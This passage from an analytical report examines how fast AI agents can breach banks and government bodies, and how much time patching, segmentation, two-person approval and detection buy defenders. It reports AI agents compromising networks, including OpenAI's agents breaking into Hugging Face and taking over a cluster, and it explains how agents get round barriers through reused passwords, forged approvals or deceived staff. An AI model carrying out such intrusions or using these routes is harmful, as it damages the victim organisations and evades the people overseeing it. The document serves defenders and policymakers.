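Attackers don't publish their results, so a case usually becomes known because the attacker made a mistake or someone was watching. The attacker in the Mexican case left a server open, and GTG-1002 used a model whose developer could see how it was being used. A careful attacker running an open-weight model on private hardware would have avoided both kinds of exposure. This may partly explain why, as RUSI observed, most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models.

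The companies that report these intrusions have interests of their own. Gambit and Trend Micro sell protection against such attacks, and Trend Micro ends its analysis by pointing readers to its products. Anthropic argues in its account of GTG-1002 that the abilities the group misused also make Claude crucial for defence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes both the June break-in to OpenAI's own service and the takeover of its cluster on 19 July.

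The Hugging Face dates deserve more trust than the rest because the victim and the company whose agents attacked it both place the entry on 11 July and the end of the intrusion on 13 July. Each worked from its own records, and they had different reasons to exaggerate or minimize the incident.

The broadest dataset on misuse, Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, contains little about what attackers do after they get in. Only about 100 of the actions it classified were lateral movement, and one long campaign could account for most of them. The study also ends in March 2026, before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so it covers none of the models that finished The Last Ones.

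Reported times also tend to exclude failed attempts, as ExploitGym's averages did. GTG-1002 tried to break into about 30 organisations, and nobody has published how many hours Claude spent on the ones it never entered. Counting only successes makes an agent look faster than an attacker should expect it to be against a target chosen in advance.

Intrusions missing from the record could also bias it in the other direction. The intruders at OPM and Bangladesh Bank each went unnoticed for about a year. An equally well hidden intrusion that began with an AI agent's help in the summer of 2026 might not be discovered until the summer of 2027.

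## How much time does patching buy?

Once a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the software before and after it to find the vulnerability, then try to build a working exploit before every organisation has updated its machines. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview built its first working exploit from a set of Firefox patches in just under an hour. Most organisations take weeks to finish installing a patch.

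How much an organisation gains by patching faster depends on how often intruders get in by exploiting software vulnerabilities. They did so in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers October 2024 to November 2025. The share was 22% in finance and insurance, slightly above phishing at 20%. In public administration it was 40%, so faster patching would probably prevent a larger share of break-ins at government bodies than at banks. Verizon cautions that differences between industries partly reflect their reporting rules.

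### The defender's steps

Before a patch can protect a bank, the bank's staff have to learn that the vulnerability exists and find every system that contains the affected software. Finding these systems is hard when the software is a component inside another company's product. The staff then test the patch, get approval from whoever is responsible for the service, install it (often with a restart), and check that they haven't missed any machines.

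The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published a timetable for emergency patching. It starts when CISA adds a vulnerability to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, an agency should decide within two hours whether the vulnerability needs urgent treatment. It should install critical patches within 24 hours, after saving any evidence that switching off the machine would erase. It then has until the end of the third day to work out whether an intruder had already got in.

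Ordinary practice is much slower. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. These figures come from more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop. The 43-day median probably covers only the vulnerabilities that organisations finished fixing, so the median for all of them would be longer. But a full fix is a demanding standard, because one forgotten server puts a vulnerability in the unfixed 74%.

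### Has the window shrunk "from weeks to minutes"?

Crisanto and colleagues write that the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it has shrunk "from weeks to minutes", but they give no data for this. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* claims more cautiously that what once took weeks now takes days and "in some cases, minutes".

Three security companies publish figures that can test these claims. Rapid7 measures how long CISA takes to add a newly published, severe vulnerability to its catalogue. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) measures the time from a vulnerability's publication to the first evidence of exploitation. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from its security company Mandiant, measures the time from the patch to exploitation. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier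 figures in that series.

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Median, publication to first known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median, publication to CISA listing | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Rapid7 | Mean, publication to CISA listing | 61 days | 28.5 days |
| Google Cloud | Mean, patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | 7 days before the patch (2025, estimated) |

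All three companies find that attackers are getting faster, but none of their figures is close to minutes. VulnCheck's median is the longest because it includes old vulnerabilities that attackers have only now begun to use. Fewer than half of the vulnerabilities it added to its list in 2025 had an identifier from that year. Rapid7 counts only new and severe vulnerabilities, which attackers have more reason to exploit quickly. Its five-day figure may be too long, since CISA lists a vulnerability only after somebody has noticed attackers exploiting it.

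Google Cloud's average can be negative even if most attacks come after the patch, so it doesn't establish Google Cloud's conclusion that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists. If attackers exploited nine vulnerabilities ten days after the patch and one 160 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days. VulnCheck's data suggest that a minority of early attacks is pulling the average down in a similar way, because attackers had exploited only 23.43% of the vulnerabilities in its data on or before the day of publication, down from 28.93% in 2025. Some of these were not zero-days, because they had appeared in public advisories before they received an official identifier, as VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*.

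"From weeks to days" is therefore a fair description for severe new vulnerabilities, while "minutes" may be possible in a few cases. The main weakness of this evidence is that VulnCheck's figures stop in June 2026, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Whether a patch comes in time depends on the individual vulnerability, and the fast attacks matter most, so comparing Verizon's 43 days with VulnCheck's 80 doesn't show that defenders usually win. VulnCheck counted roughly 200 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, about 40% of the 495 it identified in the first half of the year. If the 200 include those exploited by publication day, an organisation that always patched a month after publication would have done so before the first known attack in about 60% of cases. Patching on publication day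 would have raised that to about 77%. The first known attack rarely hits that particular organisation, so a late patch still protects it against later attacks.

### When does a faster attacker gain most?

A simple model shows how the speed of patching and the speed of attack affect each other. Suppose that an organisation patches half of its remaining vulnerable machines in every period of h days. The share still open after t days is then:

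U = 2^(−t/h)

The table compares an attacker who needs five days to build an exploit with one who uses AI to do it in five hours.

| Time to patch half the machines (h) | Still open after 5 days | Still open after 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 89% | 99.5% |
| 7 days | 61% | 98% |
| 1 day | 3% | 87% |

The AI gains the attacker very little against the slowest organisation, where nearly nine in ten machines would have been open to attack anyway, but it multiplies the number of open machines at the fastest organisation by 28. Faster exploits therefore do most damage to organisations that had been patching well, because those organisations lose an advantage that the slow ones never had.

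In the same table, patching half of the unpatched machines every day instead of every 30 days leaves almost no machines open to the five-day attacker, but still leaves 87% open to the five-hour one. To get that 87% down to 3%, the organisation would have to patch half of its unpatched machines every hour.

It is hard to say which row is closest to a real bank. Verizon's 43 days is the time to patch every machine, and the last machine takes far longer than the typical one. In the model, it takes ten halvings to get from 1,000 unpatched machines down to about one, so finishing in 43 days would mean patching half the remaining machines about every four days. Verizon directly reports the time to fix half of the cases for a different problem, the security of suppliers' cloud accounts. Suppliers took a month to fix half of the cases where accounts lacked a properly secured second login check, and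 almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions.

These percentages are the chance that a randomly chosen machine is still unpatched, which is what matters to a criminal trying thousands of organisations. An intruder who wants to break into one particular bank needs only one unpatched machine. Suppose the bank has 100 vulnerable machines facing the internet, and each has a 50% chance of being patched on any day it is still vulnerable. After five days, there is a 96% chance that at least one is unpatched, and this doesn't fall below 5% until day 11. With ten machines, the chance after five days would be 27%. Taking machines off the internet can therefore help as much as patching them faster, and the NCSC advises organisations to do this for any system that doesn't need to be accessible from the internet.

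The model assumes that staff patch machines independently and at random, but a competent team would start with the ones facing the internet. It also leaves out machines that nobody ever patches, and Verizon's 26% suggests there are many.

### What slows banks and governments

Many organisations install patches in a scheduled maintenance window, often once a month, when an interruption will do least harm. If a patch comes out at a random point in a monthly cycle, the bank has a 99% chance of still being unpatched after five hours and an 83% chance after five days. These chances are close to those in the slowest row of the table, no matter how quickly staff work once the window opens.

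Banks also have change freezes, periods such as the end of the financial year when they allow only emergency changes to important systems. Attackers know when patching is likely to be slow. The attacker in the Mexican case compromised six government bodies around the New Year, when many offices have few staff available to approve or install patches.

Testing takes time because a bank's systems depend on one another. A patch that works on one server may still break a connection to a payment system that relies on the old behaviour. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mythos moment?* that payment and trading platforms run on complex layers of software from long chains of suppliers, which complicates patching. They also note that disruptions can be hard to detect and undo.

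Some old systems can't be patched because their makers no longer support them. The NCSC's Peter Haigh advises organisations to take such systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them effectively, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This is much harder to do with the system that holds a bank's accounts or a ministry's benefit records than with a forgotten test server.

When a supplier runs the software, the bank or ministry has to wait for the supplier to patch it. Verizon found that third parties were involved in 34% of breaches in finance and 36% in public administration. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services for the US government, reports that many of the services still rely on monthly vulnerability scans. A service that scans once a month could take up to a month to complete just the first two steps of patching, which are learning of a vulnerability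 and finding the affected systems.

The shortage of people affects every step. Verizon reports that the median organisation had about 50% more catalogue vulnerabilities to fix than in the previous year, and that the median time to a full fix rose by 34%. The slowdown is consistent with a growing workload and no added staff, but Verizon's figures don't establish the cause.

### Three days, or hours?

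CISA (2026) gave US civilian agencies much shorter patching deadlines in Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026. Agencies have until 7 December to start meeting them. Each deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers have already exploited the vulnerability, whether they could automate the attack, and whether the attack would give them full control. Tenable, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, lists the resulting deadlines in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

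| Deadline | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Attackers already exploit it, and it gives full control |
| 3 days | Certain other dangerous combinations, such as a reachable machine and an automatable attack that gives full control |
| 14 days | Most others that attackers already exploit, and some further high-risk ones |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

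The previous directive, from 2021, gave agencies 14 days to patch almost any recent vulnerability in the catalogue. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) calls the new deadlines unusually aggressive and shorter than those of most mature companies. The new deadlines include weekends and holidays, so an agency that learns of a vulnerability on a Friday evening has until Monday evening. Including weekends matters because the thieves at Bangladesh Bank chose a weekend for the theft and OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday.

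Under the model's assumptions, patching within three days is fast enough to beat an attacker who needs five days but far too slow for one who needs five hours. An agency that patched its machines at a steady rate over the three days would still have 93% of them unpatched after five hours. Attackers also have a head start on vulnerabilities in the catalogue, because CISA adds a vulnerability only after someone has exploited it. The strictest deadline therefore comes with a check for intruders. The agents at Hugging Face went from their first server to controlling several clusters in less than 13 hours, so an intruder could have finished long before day three.

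The three-day rule also assumes that a patch or some other way to reduce the risk already exists, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a law firm's alert.

Suppliers have to move at a similar pace. FedRAMP had planned to make its new rules on vulnerabilities mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA's directive, it brought the date forward to 7 December 2026, and it will revoke the certification of any cloud service that doesn't comply by 7 March 2027. Unless suppliers have evidence to the contrary, they must assume that attackers can automate an exploit. While they work on a permanent fix, they may make a vulnerable system unreachable from the internet, which can be much quicker than patching it.

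British advice goes further. Haigh urges organisations to find and address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together British banks and financial authorities, expects the time for fixing vulnerabilities to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours, according to Crisanto and colleagues. Neither statement is binding. Financial supervisors in Germany and Japan have also called for faster patching, but without a deadline in hours or days like CISA's.

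### The risk of patching too quickly

An untested patch can stop a payment system just as an attacker can. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. The update changed how CrowdStrike's software detected attacks rather than fixing a vulnerability, but a bad patch installed everywhere at once could do the same damage.

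The Institute of International Finance, an association of banks and other financial firms, accepts some of this risk. According to Crisanto and colleagues, it argues that banks should patch outside their usual maintenance windows and that people should regard planned downtime as evidence of responsible security rather than failure. A planned overnight interruption is certainly better than an intruder in the payment system, but customers and supervisors have long expected banking services to be available all the time.

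The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system, warned G20 finance ministers in an August 2026 letter that organisations face greater operational risks if they fail to keep up with a faster patching cycle (as reported in Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). A bank can fall behind by patching too slowly or by installing so many patches that it has no time to test them.

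The best argument against rushing every patch is that attackers ignore most vulnerabilities. For every 1,000 published in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found only 14 that attackers had begun to exploit. A bank that patched all 1,000 without testing would risk an outage each time, usually to fix a vulnerability no attacker was exploiting. CISA's system deals with this by sorting vulnerabilities first. According to Tenable, in the system's trial at one large agency, only 1% of cases fell under the three-day deadlines and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

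Sorting works less well if attackers become able to exploit almost any vulnerability easily. One that looks unimportant today could suddenly move into the three-day group, and the agency would have to patch it without having prepared. Installing an urgent patch on a few machines a few hours before the rest would catch the most obvious faults without using up the three days.

### More vulnerabilities to fix

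Aldasoro and colleagues counted critical vulnerabilities, meaning those with a severity score of at least nine out of ten. About seven a day appeared in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. The monthly number of security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The longer trend probably has causes besides AI, because there is also more software now and more people are looking for its weaknesses.

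Many of the potential vulnerabilities AI has found have yet to reach the people who install patches. By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic's 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing had led to only 126 published vulnerabilities, or about one in 180. Some of the rest may be false alarms or too minor to publish, and others may still be awaiting a patch. If even a tenth of the unpublished findings eventually need patches, the backlog will grow considerably.

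The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how AI-generated vulnerability reports have arrived faster than people could assess them. Some programmes that accept such reports have shut down, including the one run by cURL, a widely used software project. Fake exploits add to the work. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities published in 2025, and much of the increase over the previous year came from AI-generated code, some of which was misleading or did not work.

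So far, the rise in vulnerabilities has not led to many more attacks. The total number published rose in early 2026, but the number that attackers exploited within a month of publication stayed about the same. Martin reports that by 1 September nobody had seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed vulnerabilities. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI tools, or 1.3%, about the same as the 1.4% for vulnerabilities in general.

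Garrity concludes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that frontier AI is for now more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find weaknesses first. That may be right, but the data include only the 1,061 vulnerabilities that somebody reported. An attacker who found one with AI would keep it secret. Each published fix also gives attackers a patch to study, which may leave organisations that are slow to install it worse off than if nobody had found the vulnerability.

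### Can AI speed up the fixing?

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search the government's already public code for vulnerabilities. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

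Most of the gain was in finding vulnerabilities. One team had a series of AI agents check one another's conclusions, and in one case an agent lowered the severity of a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. A person still had to read every line and deal with the false alarms. The Centre warns that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can confirm them, and that "finding isn't the same as fixing". It thinks AI could also help write patches, but it gives no figures for how long the repairs took. The next phase will extend the work to unpublished government code.

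Crisanto and colleagues describe a new US clearing house called Gold Eagle, which an executive order set up to coordinate the discovery, confirmation and patching of vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure. There is a good economic case for such a clearing house. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that companies left to themselves will search too little for vulnerabilities in shared software, because a company that finds one receives only part of the benefit. A clearing house could also save a thousand banks from each confirming the same finding. It could do less to speed up testing and installing patches, which each bank would still have to do on its own systems.

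### Zero-days and stolen passwords

Faster patching doesn't protect against a zero-day, because no patch exists yet. According to VulnCheck, 56.4% of the vulnerabilities that ransomware gangs used in 2025 first became known because somebody was already exploiting them as zero-days. The gangs may have started using some of these only after a patch was available, so faster patching might still have prevented some of their attacks.

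AI could make zero-days more common. OpenAI's agents built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the latest version of Linux, and a criminal with a similar system would have no reason to report the vulnerabilities to the maintainers. There is no sign of an increase in the field data yet. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited by the day they were published fell in early 2026. Separately, no outside company will patch software that a bank wrote for itself.

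Patching also doesn't stop an intruder who signs in with a valid password. In Verizon's data for finance, intruders first got in through phishing or credential abuse in 35% of cases, and through exploited vulnerabilities in 22%. The OPM intruder used a contractor's credentials, which no patch would have prevented. Installing a patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

Patches on internal machines can still delay an intruder who got in by these routes. An intruder with an ordinary employee's account may need an exploit like those for Linux to gain higher rights. If the bank has patched the vulnerability that exploit uses, the intruder has to find another vulnerability or another password.

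## How much do network segmentation and access controls slow an intruder?

An intruder who gets in despite patching still has to move through the network. How far they get depends on segmentation and on access controls, which determine what each person or program may do there.

Network segmentation and access controls delay an AI agent by very different amounts, depending on the barrier. Some only add work, which an agent can do at any hour and at little expense. Others require a person to act, for example by approving a payment or carrying a drive into a secure building, and more work by the agent doesn't make that happen sooner.

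### How the barriers work

A firewall between two network zones lets through only traffic that its rules allow. A bank might let branch laptops connect to the email server but not to the servers that hold accounts. To reach those servers, an intruder on a laptop would have to find and take over a machine that is allowed to connect to both zones. Crisanto and colleagues report that financial authorities also recommend "zero trust", an approach in which the network checks every request for access, even one from inside.

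Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its owner's job requires. If a payroll clerk can open only payroll records, an intruder who steals the clerk's password gets those records and has to find another account to go further. Administrators need much wider rights, so many organisations give them a separate machine for administrative work, with no email or web browsing. Administrators who sign in on an ordinary office computer may expose their credentials to an intruder who is already on it.

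Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone, so an intruder can't log in with a stolen password alone. It does less against an intruder on a computer where an employee has already signed in, because it protects only the login. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh recommends passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key on the user's device, and multi-factor login wherever passkeys aren't possible.

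An isolated network has no connection to the internet or the office network, so people have to carry data in and out. Under two-person approval, one employee enters a payment and another has to approve it before the bank sends it.

| Barrier | What the intruder needs | Does more agent time help? |
|---|---|---|
| Network zones | A permitted route between them | Yes, if a route exists |
| Least privilege | An account with wider rights | Yes |
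| Separate administrator machines | Control of such a machine, or the same rights by another route | Yes, but the search is longer |
| Multi-factor login | The user's device or cooperation | A little |
| Isolated network | Somebody to carry data across | No |
| Two-person approval | A second employee's consent | No, if the consent is real |

### What tests of AI agents show

No known experiment has tested an AI agent on the same network with and without its internal barriers. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that most tests of AI hacking tools have used single machines, narrow tasks, simulations or flat networks, which have no internal barriers.

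Researchers don't have an agreed way to measure how segmented a network is, either. Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, proposes using the share of pairs of machines that the network's rules prevent from communicating directly:

S = 1 − E / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of machines and E is the number of pairs that may communicate. An average machine can connect directly to (n − 1)(1 − S) others. Dube suggests that financial firms might aim for an S of at least 0.6. In a network of 1,000 machines, an S of 0.6 would still let an intruder on an average machine connect directly to about 400 others.

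Raising S to 0.99 would cut the number of machines an intruder can reach directly from 400 to ten. But if the permitted connections were spread at random, the intruder could still reach nearly every machine through a chain of about four connections, after taking over each machine along the way. Dube deliberately leaves such chains out of the measure, so it shows how many machines an intruder can try at once but not how long the whole attack would take.

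*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) comes closest to measuring the delay. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 on two professional cyber ranges with no defenders. One simulates a company with about 20 machines, which the agent took over in 4 hours 11 minutes in the better of two sessions. The other simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency, each with its own firewalls and user account system. The agent needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over both organizations.

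The second range took more than 11 times as long, but segmentation doesn't explain all of the difference. The agent had to take over two organisations instead of one, and the researchers also used the sessions to compare agent setups. The agent took over one of the two, the healthcare provider, in a session of 11 hours 24 minutes, after a four-hour session in which it had taken only the firewalls. One organisation on the second range therefore took between 11 and 16 hours, roughly three to four times as long as the company.

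The company's network was divided into seven zones, but they added little delay because the agent had passwords for the equipment that separated them. The firewalls and monitoring systems still had default passwords, and staff had reused other passwords. The agent did not exploit any software vulnerabilities, so better patching would not have delayed it.

In another run, an AI defender changed all the passwords in the company's main account system, and the attack took just over 12 hours, about three times as long. The defender took other measures too, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute most of the delay to the password changes. The attacker eventually recovered one of the new passwords from a monitoring system that still had its default password.

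*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) used the same two ranges and attacking model, with an AI defender in every experiment. The attackers compromised the company in all ten experiments, and in one they controlled its whole network within 84 minutes. On the two-organisation range, they took over no machines in nine of ten experiments, and in the other they took over two after the defender's session had ended.

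Balassone and colleagues' conclusion that network layout alone decided the outcome is too strong, because the two ranges also differ in their passwords and each attack lasted only about five and a half hours. The researchers argue that more time would have changed nothing because the attackers had started repeating themselves, but the same model had already beaten the second range when it had longer and no opponent. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, so a limit of five and a half hours would have prevented at least half of its successes.

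Two of the experiments are better evidence that the barriers themselves worked. In one, the defender never noticed the attacker, but the passwords were strong enough that the attacker took no machines after more than 80,000 guesses. In the other, the attacker found valid passwords, but a firewall blocked it from going further.

Both papers come largely from Alias Robotics, a company that develops AI security agents, and the attacker was an older model that never finished The Last Ones. Newer models are harder to stop. Both Astra models reliably took over Zero Energy despite its separate networks, so dividing a network into several zones is clearly not enough by itself to keep out the best current models. The result is much weaker evidence about the outer barriers, because a setup error let the models start further inside than AISI intended.

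Mathur says the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation. If AISI runs the same model from both of its planned starting points, outside and inside, the difference in time would directly measure how much delay the outer barriers add.

### Barriers with a way round them

A barrier adds little time if the intruder can take another route. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested Opus 4.6 on a network of 30 machines for up to an hour. It reached 20 of its 30 targets but none of the ten in the database zone, because it never found the connection that led there. When a defender protected only one machine, the attacker still reached 18 to 21 targets, mostly because it could use other machines as an equivalent way in.

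The attacker reached nothing when the defenders made every machine refuse connections by default. But this also made the servers unreachable, and a bank that did the same would have to stop serving its customers. Every service a bank runs needs some permitted connections, which an intruder may be able to use.

*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (2021) analyzed network data from two companies and found that very fine segmentation, down to individual applications, cut the number of ways an intruder could exploit the network by 99%. An intruder would need much longer to find a route, but the segmentation may not keep them out, because they need only one of the routes that remain.

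An intruder who plans around the firewalls also succeeds more often than one who tries everything. *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026) tested attack scripts written by a language model on six simulated networks. The script that took account of firewall rules succeeded in 94.5% of runs, compared with 80% for one that probed every machine it could find. The better script succeeded every time on five of the networks, so its success rate on the sixth must have been about 67%. Each simulated run took a fraction of a second, so these results don't show how long a real attack would take.

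### Four barriers in a row

Suppose that an agent has to pass four barriers to reach a bank's payment system and has a 70% chance of passing each one. If the barriers are independent, its chance of passing all four is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

The agent would succeed in 24% of attempts. A fifth barrier of the same quality would reduce that to 17%.

How much a 24% success rate should reassure the bank depends on why the other attempts fail. If the agent fails through bad luck and can try again unnoticed, it has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If it fails because it can't find a weakness in one of the barriers, it will fail at that barrier every time. In that case, it would break into only about a quarter of banks with these defences, however often it tried.

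The calculation also assumes that passing one barrier doesn't make the next any easier, and a shared password breaks that assumption. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent finds an administrator's password that opens all four barriers. Its overall chance of success is then:

0.3 + (0.7 × 0.24) = 0.47

One reused password has nearly doubled the agent's chances, and it would also shorten the attack. If each of the four barriers took four hours, the agent would need 16 hours to pass them one at a time, but with the shared password it would need little more than the time it took to find the password. Something similar happened on the two-organisation range, where the agent cracked a shared administrator password and got into six machines it had been unable to reach. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the shared password the most damaging weakness in the exercise.

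A shared supplier can have the same effect. If one company manages three of the four barriers, and control of its systems opens all three, the agent effectively faces two barriers and succeeds 49% of the time.

Sharing a supplier can also make banks more likely to be breached together. If ten banks each had a 24% chance of being breached and their defences were independent, the chance of all ten being breached would be less than one in a million. If the same supplier ran all four barriers for all ten banks, that chance could be as high as 24%. A bank that checks only its own defences would miss this risk, because its own chance of being breached is 24% in both cases.

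### Payment systems at banks

When a bank separates its payment systems from its office network, an intruder who can read its email must get past extra barriers to move its money. Bangladesh Bank had little of this separation when thieves stole from it in 2016. After the theft, SWIFT set up its Customer Security Programme. Banks that use SWIFT must declare each year whether they meet a set of mandatory controls, including a protected zone for their SWIFT systems, limits on administrator accounts and multi-factor login.

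These controls address the weaknesses that made the Bangladesh theft easier. But SWIFT doesn't run its customers' networks, so each bank has to maintain the separation itself. That can be difficult when banks merge or combine their data centres. Dube warns that such projects often open many new connections between previously separate systems.

Two-person approval could delay an agent for longer than any firewall. If an agent took control of a bank's office network at 6 p.m. on a Friday and needed an employee to approve a payment, it might have to wait until 9 a.m. on Monday, however fast the model was. That wait is 63 hours, about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy.

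Two-person approval works only if the intruder can't control the second person's consent. When both employees approve in the same software, an intruder who controls that software may be able to forge their approval. The requirement is then one more technical barrier, which an agent may get past with enough effort. The bank is better protected if the second employee has to use a separate physical device or phone the customer, although an agent could still try to deceive that employee.

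Customers make far too many small payments for staff to approve each one, so banks usually require staff approval only for large or unusual transfers. This requirement therefore limits the size of a theft more than it protects any particular account. It doesn't protect a bank's records, because copying customer data doesn't require a payment.

### Old systems and shared suppliers in government

Government departments often have to protect systems too old for modern access controls. The UK National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) counted at least 228 "legacy" systems in departments in March 2024, and the government did not know how vulnerable they were to attack. Departments had rated 28% of them red, meaning problems were both likely and serious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes*. The US Government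 Accountability Office has long given similar warnings about old federal systems.

Professional Security reports that the auditors are concerned about these systems because their makers don't support them, few people have the skills to maintain them, and many have publicly known vulnerabilities. In 2019 the government estimated that it spent nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT budget on keeping such systems running, leaving less to replace them.

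Segmentation is especially useful for a system like this because a department can control the traffic around a machine it can't patch. But a benefits or tax system has to exchange records with many newer ones, and each connection is a possible route in. The department also has to know what it owns, because staff can't write sensible rules for a machine they don't know exists. In 2024, independent assessors found significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical systems, and the audit lists tracking of equipment and software among the controls that were weak across departments.

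Staff shortages make this harder. In 2023–24, several departments had more than half of their cyber security posts vacant. All these figures predate the models that can cross a simulated network, and departments may since have filled posts and replaced some systems. The figures describe general weaknesses, so they can't be turned into a number of hours for any one department.

The breached Mexican systems also often lacked basic controls. Crisanto and colleagues, drawing on Gambit's investigation, report that standard measures such as patching, changing passwords and segmentation could have dealt with many of the weaknesses the attacker used. Some better-configured victims did contain the agent. The pace of that campaign is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an attacker could breach a well-run ministry.

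It is unclear how many organisations are in the stronger group. According to Help Net Security, Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British organisations' networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

Outside suppliers can weaken even a carefully segmented network. The intruder who stole OPM's records got in with a contractor's credentials. A firewall that lets a contractor through will usually let through anyone using the contractor's account. Least privilege limits the damage by restricting that account to the systems the contractor works on, and multi-factor login makes the account harder to steal.

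### Classified networks

A classified network with no outside connection is the hardest of these targets for an AI agent to reach. Searching for longer doesn't help the agent, because no electronic route exists. Somebody has to carry a device or a file across, either knowingly or by mistake. In 2008, for example, malicious software reached classified US military networks on a removable drive.

Isolation would also stop an AI agent inside the network from contacting the strongest models, which run in their developers' data centres. A human spy inside the building would not have this problem. Any software that got across would have to work without the model's help, or bring a model small enough to run on whatever hardware it found. Its creators couldn't correct its mistakes, and stolen files would need a separate way out.

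The time to break in would therefore depend mainly on how long it took to recruit or deceive someone with access, or to wait for them to make a mistake. This could take months or never happen, and a larger token budget would make little difference. Most government services can't have this protection because the public has to be able to use them. A tax authority that accepts online returns needs at least one route from the internet to its records, however many barriers it puts along the way.

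## Can defenders notice and stop an AI agent in time?

Internal barriers can turn a four-hour attack into a twelve-hour one, but the extra eight hours help a bank only if somebody notices the intruder and acts. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects attacks by the newest models to be detectable, according to Diario TI, but warns that this is useful only if defenders react in time. They succeed if:

time to detect + time to contain < time the intruder needs to reach the objective

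The time an attacker needs and the time defenders take to remove it are both counted from initial access. Whether the defenders respond fast enough depends on what they are protecting. If a bank takes 24 hours to remove an intruder who got in on a Friday evening, the intruder may steal customer records overnight but no money, because a large payment would have had to wait for an employee's approval on Monday.

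### From the first alert to recovery

Monitoring software raises an alert when it detects something unusual, such as an employee's account signing in to a server it has never used before. An analyst in the security operations centre (SOC) then judges whether this is an attack or an employee with a new task. If it looks like an attack, somebody with enough authority decides what to disconnect. Staff isolate the affected machines from the rest of the network and disable any stolen accounts. Finally, they rebuild machines, replace passwords and check whether the intruder changed any records.

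A delay at any of these steps can prevent defenders from stopping the agent in time. In the incidents of summer 2026, the slowest step was the alert at UK AISI, the judgement of an early alert at OpenAI, and containment at Hugging Face. A quicker weekend response would therefore have helped Hugging Face more than a quicker alert.

The decision can be slow even when the evidence is good. A senior manager usually has to approve disconnecting a payment system, and an analyst could spend an hour of a five-hour attack waking that manager at 3 a.m. and explaining the problem. Crisanto and colleagues report that financial supervisors now expect banks' boards and managers to organise themselves so they can assess a threat and decide more quickly.

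### How fast intruders spread and how long they go unnoticed

CrowdStrike reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, 65% faster than the previous year, when the average must have been about 48 minutes. CrowdStrike sells software for detecting intruders, and its averages cover only the intrusions it saw. If the 29-minute figure is right, a SOC that takes an hour to isolate the first compromised machine will usually be too late to keep the intruder from reaching a second. The bank could still stop the intruder in time, because the second machine may be a long way from anything valuable.

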